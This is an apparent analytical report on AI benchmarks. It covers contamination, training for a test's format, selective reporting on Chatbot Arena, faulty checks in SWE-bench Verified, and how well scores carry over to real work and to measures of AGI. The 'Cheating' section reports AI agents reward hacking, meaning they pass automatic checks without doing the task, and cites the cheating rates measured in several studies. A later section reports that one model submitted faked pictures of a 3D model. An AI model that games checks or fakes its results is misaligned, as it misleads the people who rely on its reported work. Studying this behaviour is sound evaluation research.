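The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will focus on what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. In September, ARC Prize was also considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI systems can improve themselves. Such tasks will be harder to score than those in ARC-AGI-3, where software can recognise a completed level and count the moves. Scoring invention also requires deciding whether an idea is new and whether it is good.

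## How can scores rise faster than ability?

Custom harnesses raised some ARC-AGI-3 scores, and practice on similar puzzles may have helped with ARC-AGI-2. Scores on almost any benchmark can rise for similar reasons. A model may have seen the questions in training, or it may cheat. Its developer may have trained it for that style of test or published only the best of many results. The measured effects range from almost nothing to a score five times too high.

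### Questions a model has seen before

Researchers can check for contamination by writing a second version of a test, with new questions of the same kind and difficulty. A model that has learned the skill should do about equally well on both versions, while one that has memorized answers should do worse on the new one. Researchers can also alter the existing questions. For example, changing four batches to six in the GSM8K problem about Beth's cookies changes the answer from 6 to 9. A model that still answers 6 has probably memorized the original answer.

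In 2024, a team at Scale AI made GSM1k, a version of GSM8K with about 1,200 new problems written by people. The worst-affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Models that could more easily reproduce GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause. But the leading models of the time lost little or nothing, and even the worst-affected models solved many of the new problems.

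The same year, researchers at Apple created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. GPT-4o lost less than half a point, while several smaller models lost much more. These drops are harder to interpret than drops on a fresh copy of the benchmark, because new numbers can make the arithmetic harder. Bean and colleagues similarly point out that AIME, a mathematics exam that doesn't allow calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A good score therefore doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

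A model may have seen the questions even if its score drops only slightly, because a strong model gains little from remembering them. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20% of a test. If it can solve 60% of the other questions by itself, it scores 68%, which is 8 points too high. If it can solve 95% of them, it scores 96%, which is only 1 point too high. Contamination therefore distorts scores most on tests that are still hard for models, and researchers rely on those tests to compare the best models.

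### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from public software projects. In each task, a model gets the description of a problem and the code as it was before programmers fixed it. The model writes its own fix, which has to pass hidden checks that came with the original one. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 older tasks and keep the sound ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 because it found that models had seen some of the tasks in training and that many of the checks rejected correct fixes.

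OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about every task, over 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks. Given only a task's ID number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash repeated parts of the task's description and the exact rule for valid usernames that the fix had introduced.

The published examples from the other two models are less convincing. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short hint that the program shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. The fix was to stop early in that case, so the hint already contained much of it. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, but the fix deleted the lines containing that comment, so Claude could have learned it from any copy of the software from before the fix.

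OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks the models recalled. The best clue to the size of the effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, and the best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. If GPT-5.2 solved most of them from memory, contamination added about as many points as those six months of apparent progress. But earlier models may have remembered some of the same fixes, in which case less of the rise came from memory.

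The faulty checks have the opposite effect, because they lower scores. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or 82 of them:

- In 49 tasks, the checks required details that the description didn't mention. One set of checks looks for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails.
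- In 26 tasks, the checks covered more than the description asked for. One description covers a single problem, but its checks also test for two others that the original programmers fixed at the same time.
- The other 7 tasks had various faults.

Probably far less than 59.4% of the whole benchmark is faulty, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 struggled with. But the 82 faulty tasks it found make up 16.4% of the total. If no one could pass them without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best model was less than 3 points below that, so scores had almost no room to rise through skill alone.

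Scores could still rise through memory. When a check requires a name that the task description leaves out, a model that has memorized the original fix can pass where a better programmer would fail. The checks for one Django task require a setting called `edit_only`. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. The model may have learned this from Django's public release notes without seeing the benchmark. This information helped so much only because the task description left out the setting's name.

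OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The same kind of questioning found far fewer signs of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still reports results on 484 of the old benchmark's tasks but labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI greatly improved its harness in February 2026, so any rise in scores across that date may be partly due to the harness.

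### Practising for a kind of test

ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two ways of preparing a system too closely for a benchmark. Task-specific overfitting means training a system on the tasks in the test, or having someone who knows those tasks design its harness. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing it for that type of task in general, for example by training it on many imitations of the test's tasks.

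A secret test set prevents developers from training a model on the test tasks themselves, but they can still train it on imitations of the public tasks. To produce these automatically, they prompt a model to invent and solve similar tasks, and a program checks the solutions. They then train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeat the process. According to the paper, this can produce millions of practice tasks. ARC Prize suspects that such practice helped models on its first two benchmarks, partly because Gemini had learned the benchmarks' colour code.

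*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such practice on another kind of test. The researchers used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They trained several versions of a model on the same total amount of data, varying how much came from the Arena. They then tested each version on ArenaHard, a separate set of Arena-style prompts on which another AI model picks the better answer.

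The version without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, and the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The Arena data had only limited benefits on other tasks. A developer who published only the ArenaHard result would seem to have a much better model, when most of the gain was in answering one kind of prompt.

LMArena, which runs the Arena, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and no human votes, so the result doesn't show that anyone could gain as much on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had already pointed out that scores on the two have a correlation of 98.6%. But a correlation across existing models may weaken once developers start training for one of the tests, so LMArena's objection is reasonable.

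A benchmark can also lose value without anyone training on its tasks or imitations of them. Bean and colleagues point out that when a whole field tries to do better on a popular benchmark, researchers keep the techniques that raise the score and drop the rest. After some years, the techniques that remain suit that benchmark especially well.

Whether such practice makes a score misleading depends on what people conclude from the score. A model that has practised on millions of programming problems is better at programming, and a programming benchmark should show that. The same amount of practice on ARC-style puzzles undermines ARC-AGI scores, because ARC Prize designed those puzzles to measure how well a system copes without practice.

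### Picking the best of many scores

Developers can also raise a score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. This works even if all the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck.

Suppose two versions both have a true score of 1200, but each measured score is equally likely to be 1190 or 1210. In three of the four equally likely outcomes, at least one version gets 1210, and in the fourth both get 1190. The higher of the two scores therefore averages 1205, 5 points above the true score.

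The table shows the average gain from publishing the best of several equally good versions, if the errors follow a bell curve. The gain grows with the number of versions and the amount of noise. A margin of ±20 points means that 95% of measured scores fall within 20 points of the true score.

| Versions tested | Margin of ±20 points | Margin of ±10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +6 | +3 |
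| 10 | +16 | +8 |
| 27 | +20 | +10 |
| 50 | +23 | +11 |

Chatbot Arena let developers test unreleased models anonymously and keep the scores private. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. To see what such testing could achieve, they submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of about ±20, and four other models ranked between them.

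LMArena replies that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is only statistical noise. This is true, but it also means that a developer who publishes the higher of two such scores is reporting a gain due to chance.

The main dispute is about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues describe their simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena's simulation found a gain of about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes, which matches the table's figure for a margin of ±10. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their comparisons, and one with an 11-point lead should win just under 52%.

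The disagreement is partly about what to count. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from LMArena, says that Singh and colleagues mixed up luck with real differences between versions, and that helping developers find their best version is part of a benchmark's job. The bias from luck also shrinks as people vote on the released model. If the site combined 3,000 early votes with 3,000 new ones, for example, a bias of 11 points would fall to between 5 and 6.

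LMArena has the better argument about luck, whose effect is probably closer to 10 or 20 points than to 100. Its argument about real differences is weaker, because the version that Arena voters like best may not be the best at anything else. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may be luck too. But if a developer picks versions by their Arena scores, its models will increasingly suit Arena voters, much as if it had trained them on Arena data.

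The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory that tested private models, and they suspect that only some developers knew they could. LMArena says that any developer may test private models and that it has published its rules since March 2024. Neither side is neutral. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard.

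In May 2025, LMArena began marking a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The label stays until 2,000 people have voted after the model's release. A developer that tests exactly 10 models avoids the label and, according to the table, still gets about three quarters of the gain from testing 27. Singh and colleagues' first recommendation was to require developers to publish the scores of models they tested privately, but the new rules don't require this.

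### Cheating

An AI agent can also pass an automatic check without properly doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In early December 2026, the figure was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports more results from the tracker, including 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

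These rates depend heavily on the situation, so they don't show how much cheating inflates scores on other benchmarks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which 33% of agents cheated in the first round after learning that any work passing the visible tests would count. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

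*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) checked individual attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks to measure how much cheating raised their scores. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but only 26.1% without cheating, so cheating inflated the average score by more than half. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. Strict instructions not to cheat reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Earlier audits of similar tasks had found much less cheating, including one that found it in only 0.3% of attempts.

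Cheating can also hide progress. Suppose an old model solves 40% of a benchmark's tasks honestly and passes another 10% by cheating, while its successor solves 50% without cheating. Both score 50%, although the new model is better. If developers make models more honest, scores may rise more slowly than ability for a while.

### How often do benchmark designers take precautions?

Many published benchmarks are open to such problems. In their review, Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks reused material from older ones, which makes it more likely that models have already seen the questions. In 27.0%, the designers chose at least some tasks because they were easy to obtain. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

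Few of the benchmarks used statistical tests, so readers of most of the papers couldn't tell whether a higher score was more than luck. Without the margins of error, the 17-point gap between the Arena's two identical models would look like a real difference.

Even an accurate score can lead to exaggerated claims. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but its creators also describe it as a test of informal reasoning. A model could get much better at school mathematics without improving as much at other kinds of reasoning.

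The review covers only papers from six leading conferences, so it misses many benchmarks that companies and independent organisations publish themselves. Classifying the benchmarks required judgement. For the 46 papers that two experts reviewed, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Which safeguards address which problem?

No single precaution covers everything, and each one leaves a gap:

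| Problem | Main safeguard | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | New or secret questions | Practice on similar questions |
| Training for the format | Secret tasks unlike the public ones | Practice on an even wider range of tasks |
| Selective reporting | Publishing all scores, or retesting the chosen version | Versions that happen to suit one test |
| Faulty checks | Expert review of tasks and answers | Faults in tasks that nobody reviews |
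| Cheating | Examining successful attempts | Cheating that leaves no clear trace |

For public benchmarks, Bean and colleagues also recommend a canary string, a unique piece of text that designers include in the benchmark's files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. The string helps only if developers do this and people who copy the questions elsewhere copy the string too.

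Retesting removes the bias from luck only if the final score leaves out the results that the developer used to choose a version. In the example with two equal versions, the winner's first score averages 1205, but a new test of the same version would average 1200. Retesting is easy on an automatic benchmark with plenty of unused questions, but on the Arena it takes thousands of new votes.

Reviewers also need to examine passed tasks as well as failed ones. OpenAI audited tasks that o3 had trouble with, which helps find checks that reject correct fixes. But this approach is likely to miss checks that accept wrong fixes, because models pass those tasks and reviewers have no reason to revisit them. Since lenient checks raise scores, auditing only failures may make a benchmark look harsher than it is.

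Examining successful attempts can reveal both lenient checks and cheating, but it takes a lot of work. Kouremetis's study required individually examining 1,518 attempts at just 23 tasks. OpenAI reports that human experts needed several rounds of work to find the faults in SWE-bench Verified, even though the company had already paid for a careful review before publishing the benchmark.

Some safeguards also conflict. Secret tasks protect against contamination, but outsiders can't inspect them for faults and have to trust the designers that the checks are fair. SWE-bench Verified is public, so anyone can look up the task that requires a function called `get_annotation` and confirm that the description never mentions it.

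## Do benchmark gains carry over to work outside the tests?

A model can legitimately score high on a benchmark and still be hard to rely on at work. Benchmarks usually report how often a model succeeds in one attempt at a clearly described task, but people who delegate work want it done properly nearly every time, and their requests leave a lot unsaid. Benchmarks can also miss abilities, because most contain only questions that someone has already answered. In 2026, AI systems solved problems that no one had solved before.

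### Getting easy questions right every time

In November 2026, the five best models on *Humanity's First Exam* answered 96% to 98% of its everyday questions correctly on a single try. The same models averaged 85.8% under the stricter family rule, which requires 16 correct answers across four similar questions.

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models to errors in visual perception. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture, or miscounted objects. More reasoning hardly helped with these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Many wrong answers were off by one or had a single wrong element, and a user is less likely to notice such a mistake than an absurd one.

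We don't know how people would do under the family rule, because each person answered only one question per family, once. If their mistakes were random, people with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time, far less often than the best models do. That figure is probably too low, since someone who understands a question will usually get its variants right too. Even so, the results don't show that people are more reliable than the best models on these questions.

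### How small error rates add up

A small error rate matters more in a long task. If a task has 50 steps, each with a 98% chance of success, and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of finishing correctly is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 66% | 13% | less than 0.1% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

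A small gain on a nearly saturated benchmark can reflect a large gain in usefulness. If a task has 200 steps that must all succeed, and errors are independent, raising the success rate per step from 98% to 99.9% raises the chance of completing the task from about 2% to about 82%.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never corrects one. Real agents run their programs, read the error messages and try again. An agent that repairs half of its mistakes has an effective error rate of 1% per step and finishes 61% of 50-step tasks, while one that repairs nine in ten finishes 90%. Such correction probably helps explain how Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of METR's 12-hour software tasks in early 2026, since those tasks take far more than 50 steps.

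To correct a mistake, though, an agent needs some sign that it has made one. A program crash is such a sign, but miscounting the objects in a picture produces none, and a second look may give the same wrong count. On *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra had an average accuracy of 97.8%, and its chance of answering the same question correctly in all four of four samples was 97.5%. If its mistakes had been random, that chance would have been about 91.5%. The model was failing nearly the same questions every time, so asking it again would rarely help.

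Repeated mistakes of this kind also mean that the table understates the success rate for some tasks. If the failing 2% of steps all belonged to the same few tasks, up to 98% of tasks would succeed. A user who knew which tasks to avoid could then rely on the model for most work.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

On SWE-bench Verified, a model's fix only has to pass automatic checks. In a real project, a maintainer responsible for the code reads the fix and decides whether to merge it into the official version. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 fixes by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

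The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before, and approved only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its fixes approved would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the scores from the automatic checks. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed those checks.

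Some of the fixes were rejected only because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others didn't solve the problem or broke another part of the program. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of these faults, and notes that the models, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments. The gap may also be a little smaller than 24 points, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the checks. In a small sample of 27 tasks, METR found only one where the checks had rejected a good fix, but OpenAI's audit found many more such tasks among those that models kept failing.

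FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, bases its scores on maintainers' judgement. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) explains that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and listed the requirements a change must meet before they would merge it. A solution that misses any of these gets zero; otherwise, its score depends on those requirements and on less important qualities, such as readability. The model also has to write its own tests, and the benchmark runs some of these on the original code to make sure they fail, because a test that passes before the fix hasn't detected the problem.

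One FrontierCode task asks for a function that prints warnings, to replace all the code that prints them directly. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is the same, so the code would pass an ordinary test. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go there. The maintainer treated this as a reason not to merge. Other maintainers might accept it, and METR's 68% shows how much such judgements can vary. A FrontierCode score therefore partly reflects the standards of the people who wrote the tasks.

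Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks than version 1.1 and more requirements that the instructions leave unstated. For example, a prompt may describe a bug in one part of the program when the model must also find the same bug elsewhere. Scores differ much more between models on the new version. Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by 54.6% to 44.2% on version 1.1 and by 45.5% to 17.7% on version 2.0. Cognition changed several things at once, so the unstated requirements may explain only part of the larger differences.

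Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2 on the new version. The score includes deductions for smaller faults, so it doesn't measure the share of solutions that maintainers would merge. The share that meets all the essential requirements must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher.

### Do developers finish sooner with AI?

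Even code that needs corrections can save time, so the most direct test of usefulness is to time people with and without AI. METR did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

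At the time, the best models could complete 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so the slowdown surprised many experts. METR now thinks the slowdown is a little less surprising, given the gap between passing checks and satisfying maintainers. The trial had few participants, and people who know a large project well may gain the least from a model unfamiliar with it.

In METR's follow-up trial, which began later in 2025, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the trial couldn't measure AI's effect on those tasks. The raw results suggested a modest time saving, but the margins of error were wide enough to include no effect. METR thought it likely that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier and that its data understated the benefit.

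### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether AI agents can do complete freelance projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, people compare each result with a paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the index has 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

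| Date | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figures come from The Decoder. The November figures come from Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), which takes them from Anthropic's comparison. The best rate rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. Practice on one type of question would not easily explain such a rise, because the projects are so varied.

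Better harnesses contributed to the increase. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that in the July tests, a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Claude Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. It attempted only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the test. Even if it had failed the other 22, its success rate would have been 14.6%, well above the other models' rates.

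An automation rate of 41.3% doesn't mean AI can replace 41.3% of freelancers. The projects are self-contained, with a written brief and all the necessary files, but many clients change their minds or discover what they want only after seeing a draft. Demand can also change. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that projects related to AI had larger budgets and took more hours.

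Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. In an attempt that February, AI had failed all the tasks that one researcher gave it. The October results are clearly better, but a person may still need to finish or redo work that meets about two thirds of the criteria. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI then tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none reached the standard it expects of an employee.

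### Why automatic scoring favours some kinds of work

A benchmark task can be marked automatically only if a program can check the result, so designers usually describe the task much more fully than an employer would. Cognition gives an example from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the task is to write a faster version of part of a software library. The instructions list what the new version must support, what it can leave out, and how fast it must be (at least 5,000 times as fast as the original). In ordinary work, much of the skill is finding out what the requirements are.

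Benchmark tasks can differ from real work even when they come from real projects. In a review of coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that people wrote the original problem descriptions for each other, often during long discussions. A model given only the description and the final tests lacks the discussion that connected them.

Developers also find it easier to train models on tasks that a program can mark, so models are likely to improve fastest on the kind of work that benchmarks cover best. If researchers treat those benchmarks as representative of all work, they will overestimate the general rate of improvement.

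AI judges would allow benchmarks to cover more kinds of tasks, but they aren't yet accurate enough for work like the RLI's. 新智元 reports that automatic judges overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's by about two and a half times. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model. A judge could only discover this by opening the model in the right software and examining its shape, which is difficult for the same reasons as the project itself.

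Benchmarks cover the economy very unevenly. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 public benchmarks for AI agents with official descriptions of American jobs. The benchmarks covered 924 of 18,797 tasks, about 5%. They included at least one task from 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but from only 12 of 89 occupations in the group that includes doctors and nurses. Some of the missing tasks may be easy for AI, but benchmark scores provide little evidence either way.

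### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved problems avoid several of these weaknesses, because their answers can't be in the training data. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

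Among the 300 most discussed problems, counterexamples, single cases that prove a general claim false, made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The count doesn't support the idea that AI is mainly good at searching for counterexamples. One result Kelly and colleagues cite is a November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

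The ideas in such results can come almost entirely from AI. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) describes a new method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, who published the method, credit the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra and say their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the work.

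This is strong evidence of novelty, and shows that high scores on mathematics tests did not come only from remembered answers. The tests had begun to understate what models could do, since a good student and a system that makes discoveries could both get a perfect score on solved problems. The evidence for breadth is weaker. People had already chosen the problems and stated them exactly, and mathematics is an extreme case of checkable work because a proof is either valid or not. A count of solved problems also leaves out failed attempts, so users can't work out from it how likely a model is to solve the next one.

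Results from neighbouring fields fit the same pattern. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 and its sister model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. In 30 hours, the models also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can check it. This took an enormous amount of work, but it shows less originality than the physics results because people had known the proof since the 1990s.

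The computer science benchmark FrontierCS 2 removes the most important code from 48 published papers and asks agents to write something better. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 beat the researchers' own code on 28 of them. The agents had five hours and no internet access. They may have seen the papers in training, but remembering the original code would only have let them match it.

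### Forecasting and large software projects

Forecasting also rules out memorised answers, because the events haven't happened yet. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that in September 2026 AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, and that no AI had won it before.

Luck affects who wins any one contest, so a comparison of teams is more informative. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson of Metaculus reports that ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points in spring 2025. Contest questions can come from many subjects, so this result is better evidence of breadth than the mathematical results. But the contest doesn't test everything a forecaster does at work. People write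 the questions and fix in advance how to settle them, so the AI systems don't have to decide which future events are worth asking about, which is a separate skill.

Engineers have used agents to rewrite programs far larger than those in most benchmarks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervised Claude while it translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. At GitHub, one engineer, supported by a team, led a rebuild of more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. Engineer's Codex reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026) that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the engineer estimated the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

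Agents that left mistakes uncorrected at 2% of steps could not have finished projects of this size. But mistakes are unusually easy to correct when an agent is rewriting an existing program, because any difference in behavior between the old and new versions signals an error. An agent designing a new product would have no old version to compare with. These projects are good evidence that agents can keep working through a huge task, but they required little invention, and an engineer decided what to build and supervised the work.

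### Which gains have predicted outside performance?

Gains on mathematics and programming tests have carried over best, mainly to outside work that also has a clear test of success. Models became much better at solving set problems and passing automatic checks, and then began to prove open conjectures and translate whole programs. Forecasting contests suggest that some of the improvement extends to questions where the evidence is incomplete, although these questions also eventually have definite answers.

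Benchmarks have been better at showing which models are ahead than how much they can do. The automatic judges for the RLI ranked the models roughly correctly but overstated their success rates. General indexes don't reliably show the size of a lead either. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Hinchcliffe puts Claude Fable 5.2 at about 174 and GPT-6 Astra at about 169, with overlapping margins of error, yet Fable 5.2 completed twice as many RLI projects. Part of that difference may come from the harness or the budget.

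Gains on automatic checks have only partly carried over to code that maintainers would accept. In METR's study, newer models generally did better by both measures, but the adjusted rate at which maintainers would merge their code rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. That difference is uncertain and largely disappears if the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time. The models in the study are more than a year old.

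Gains in the length of tasks that AI can complete have been a poor guide to performance outside the fields where researchers measured them. Programming tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI, but 新智元 reports that this pattern did not hold across the RLI's more varied projects. A model that can complete a programming task that takes a person a day may therefore still fail at a video editing task that takes an hour.

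## How close are AI systems to human breadth of ability?

To compare an AI system's range of abilities with a person's, researchers must decide which abilities count, how well people do at each, and how to combine the results. The main attempts differ on all three points, so they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

### Performance and generality

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, rates AI systems on performance and generality. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* explains performance as how well a system does each task and generality as how many tasks it can do. Deep Blue performed well but was narrow, while an early language model such as GPT-2 was perhaps general but performed poorly. A system counts as a "competent AGI" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert AGI" if it reaches the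 90th percentile.

The word "skilled" makes this much harder. A model that knows a few dozen words of Finnish would translate it better than most of the world's adults, but to beat half of skilled adults, it would have to translate about as well as a typical Finnish translator.

According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the DeepMind paper placed leading language models at the first level, "emerging AGI", and held that no public system had reached the competent level. Todd says a 2025 update left this verdict unchanged. But the phrase "a wide range" is vague, so two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system that does well on 60% of the tasks has enough range.

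### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores an AI on ten abilities, each worth 10 points, drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this theory by giving people many different tests and grouping those on which the same people tend to do well.

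| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Vision and hearing, on which GPT-4 scored zero, account for 10 of the 30 points gained between the two models. Reasoning and mathematics account for another 13.

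These scores are less precise than they look because people assign them. The paper describes tasks and gives examples, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. A gap of a few points between two models would therefore mean little unless the same person had graded both.

The weights also reflect a view of what matters. Recognising speech is worth 4 points. Adaptation, which requires the system to infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its answers, is worth only 1. GPT-5 got full marks for recognising speech and nothing for adaptation. Someone who shares Chollet's view of intelligence would weight these items differently and give GPT-5 a lower total for the same performance.

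Hendrycks and colleagues say a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, so many people with degrees would presumably fall short. Burnell and colleagues object that earlier frameworks, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

The 57% is also more than a year old. GPT-5 lost three points in reasoning, all on adaptation and working out rules from examples. Models that score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 would probably earn most of those points. Gains in vision are less certain, since visual errors were still the main cause of wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam* in November 2026.

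In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. To pass 95%, even a model with full marks for everything else would need more than half the points for storing memories.

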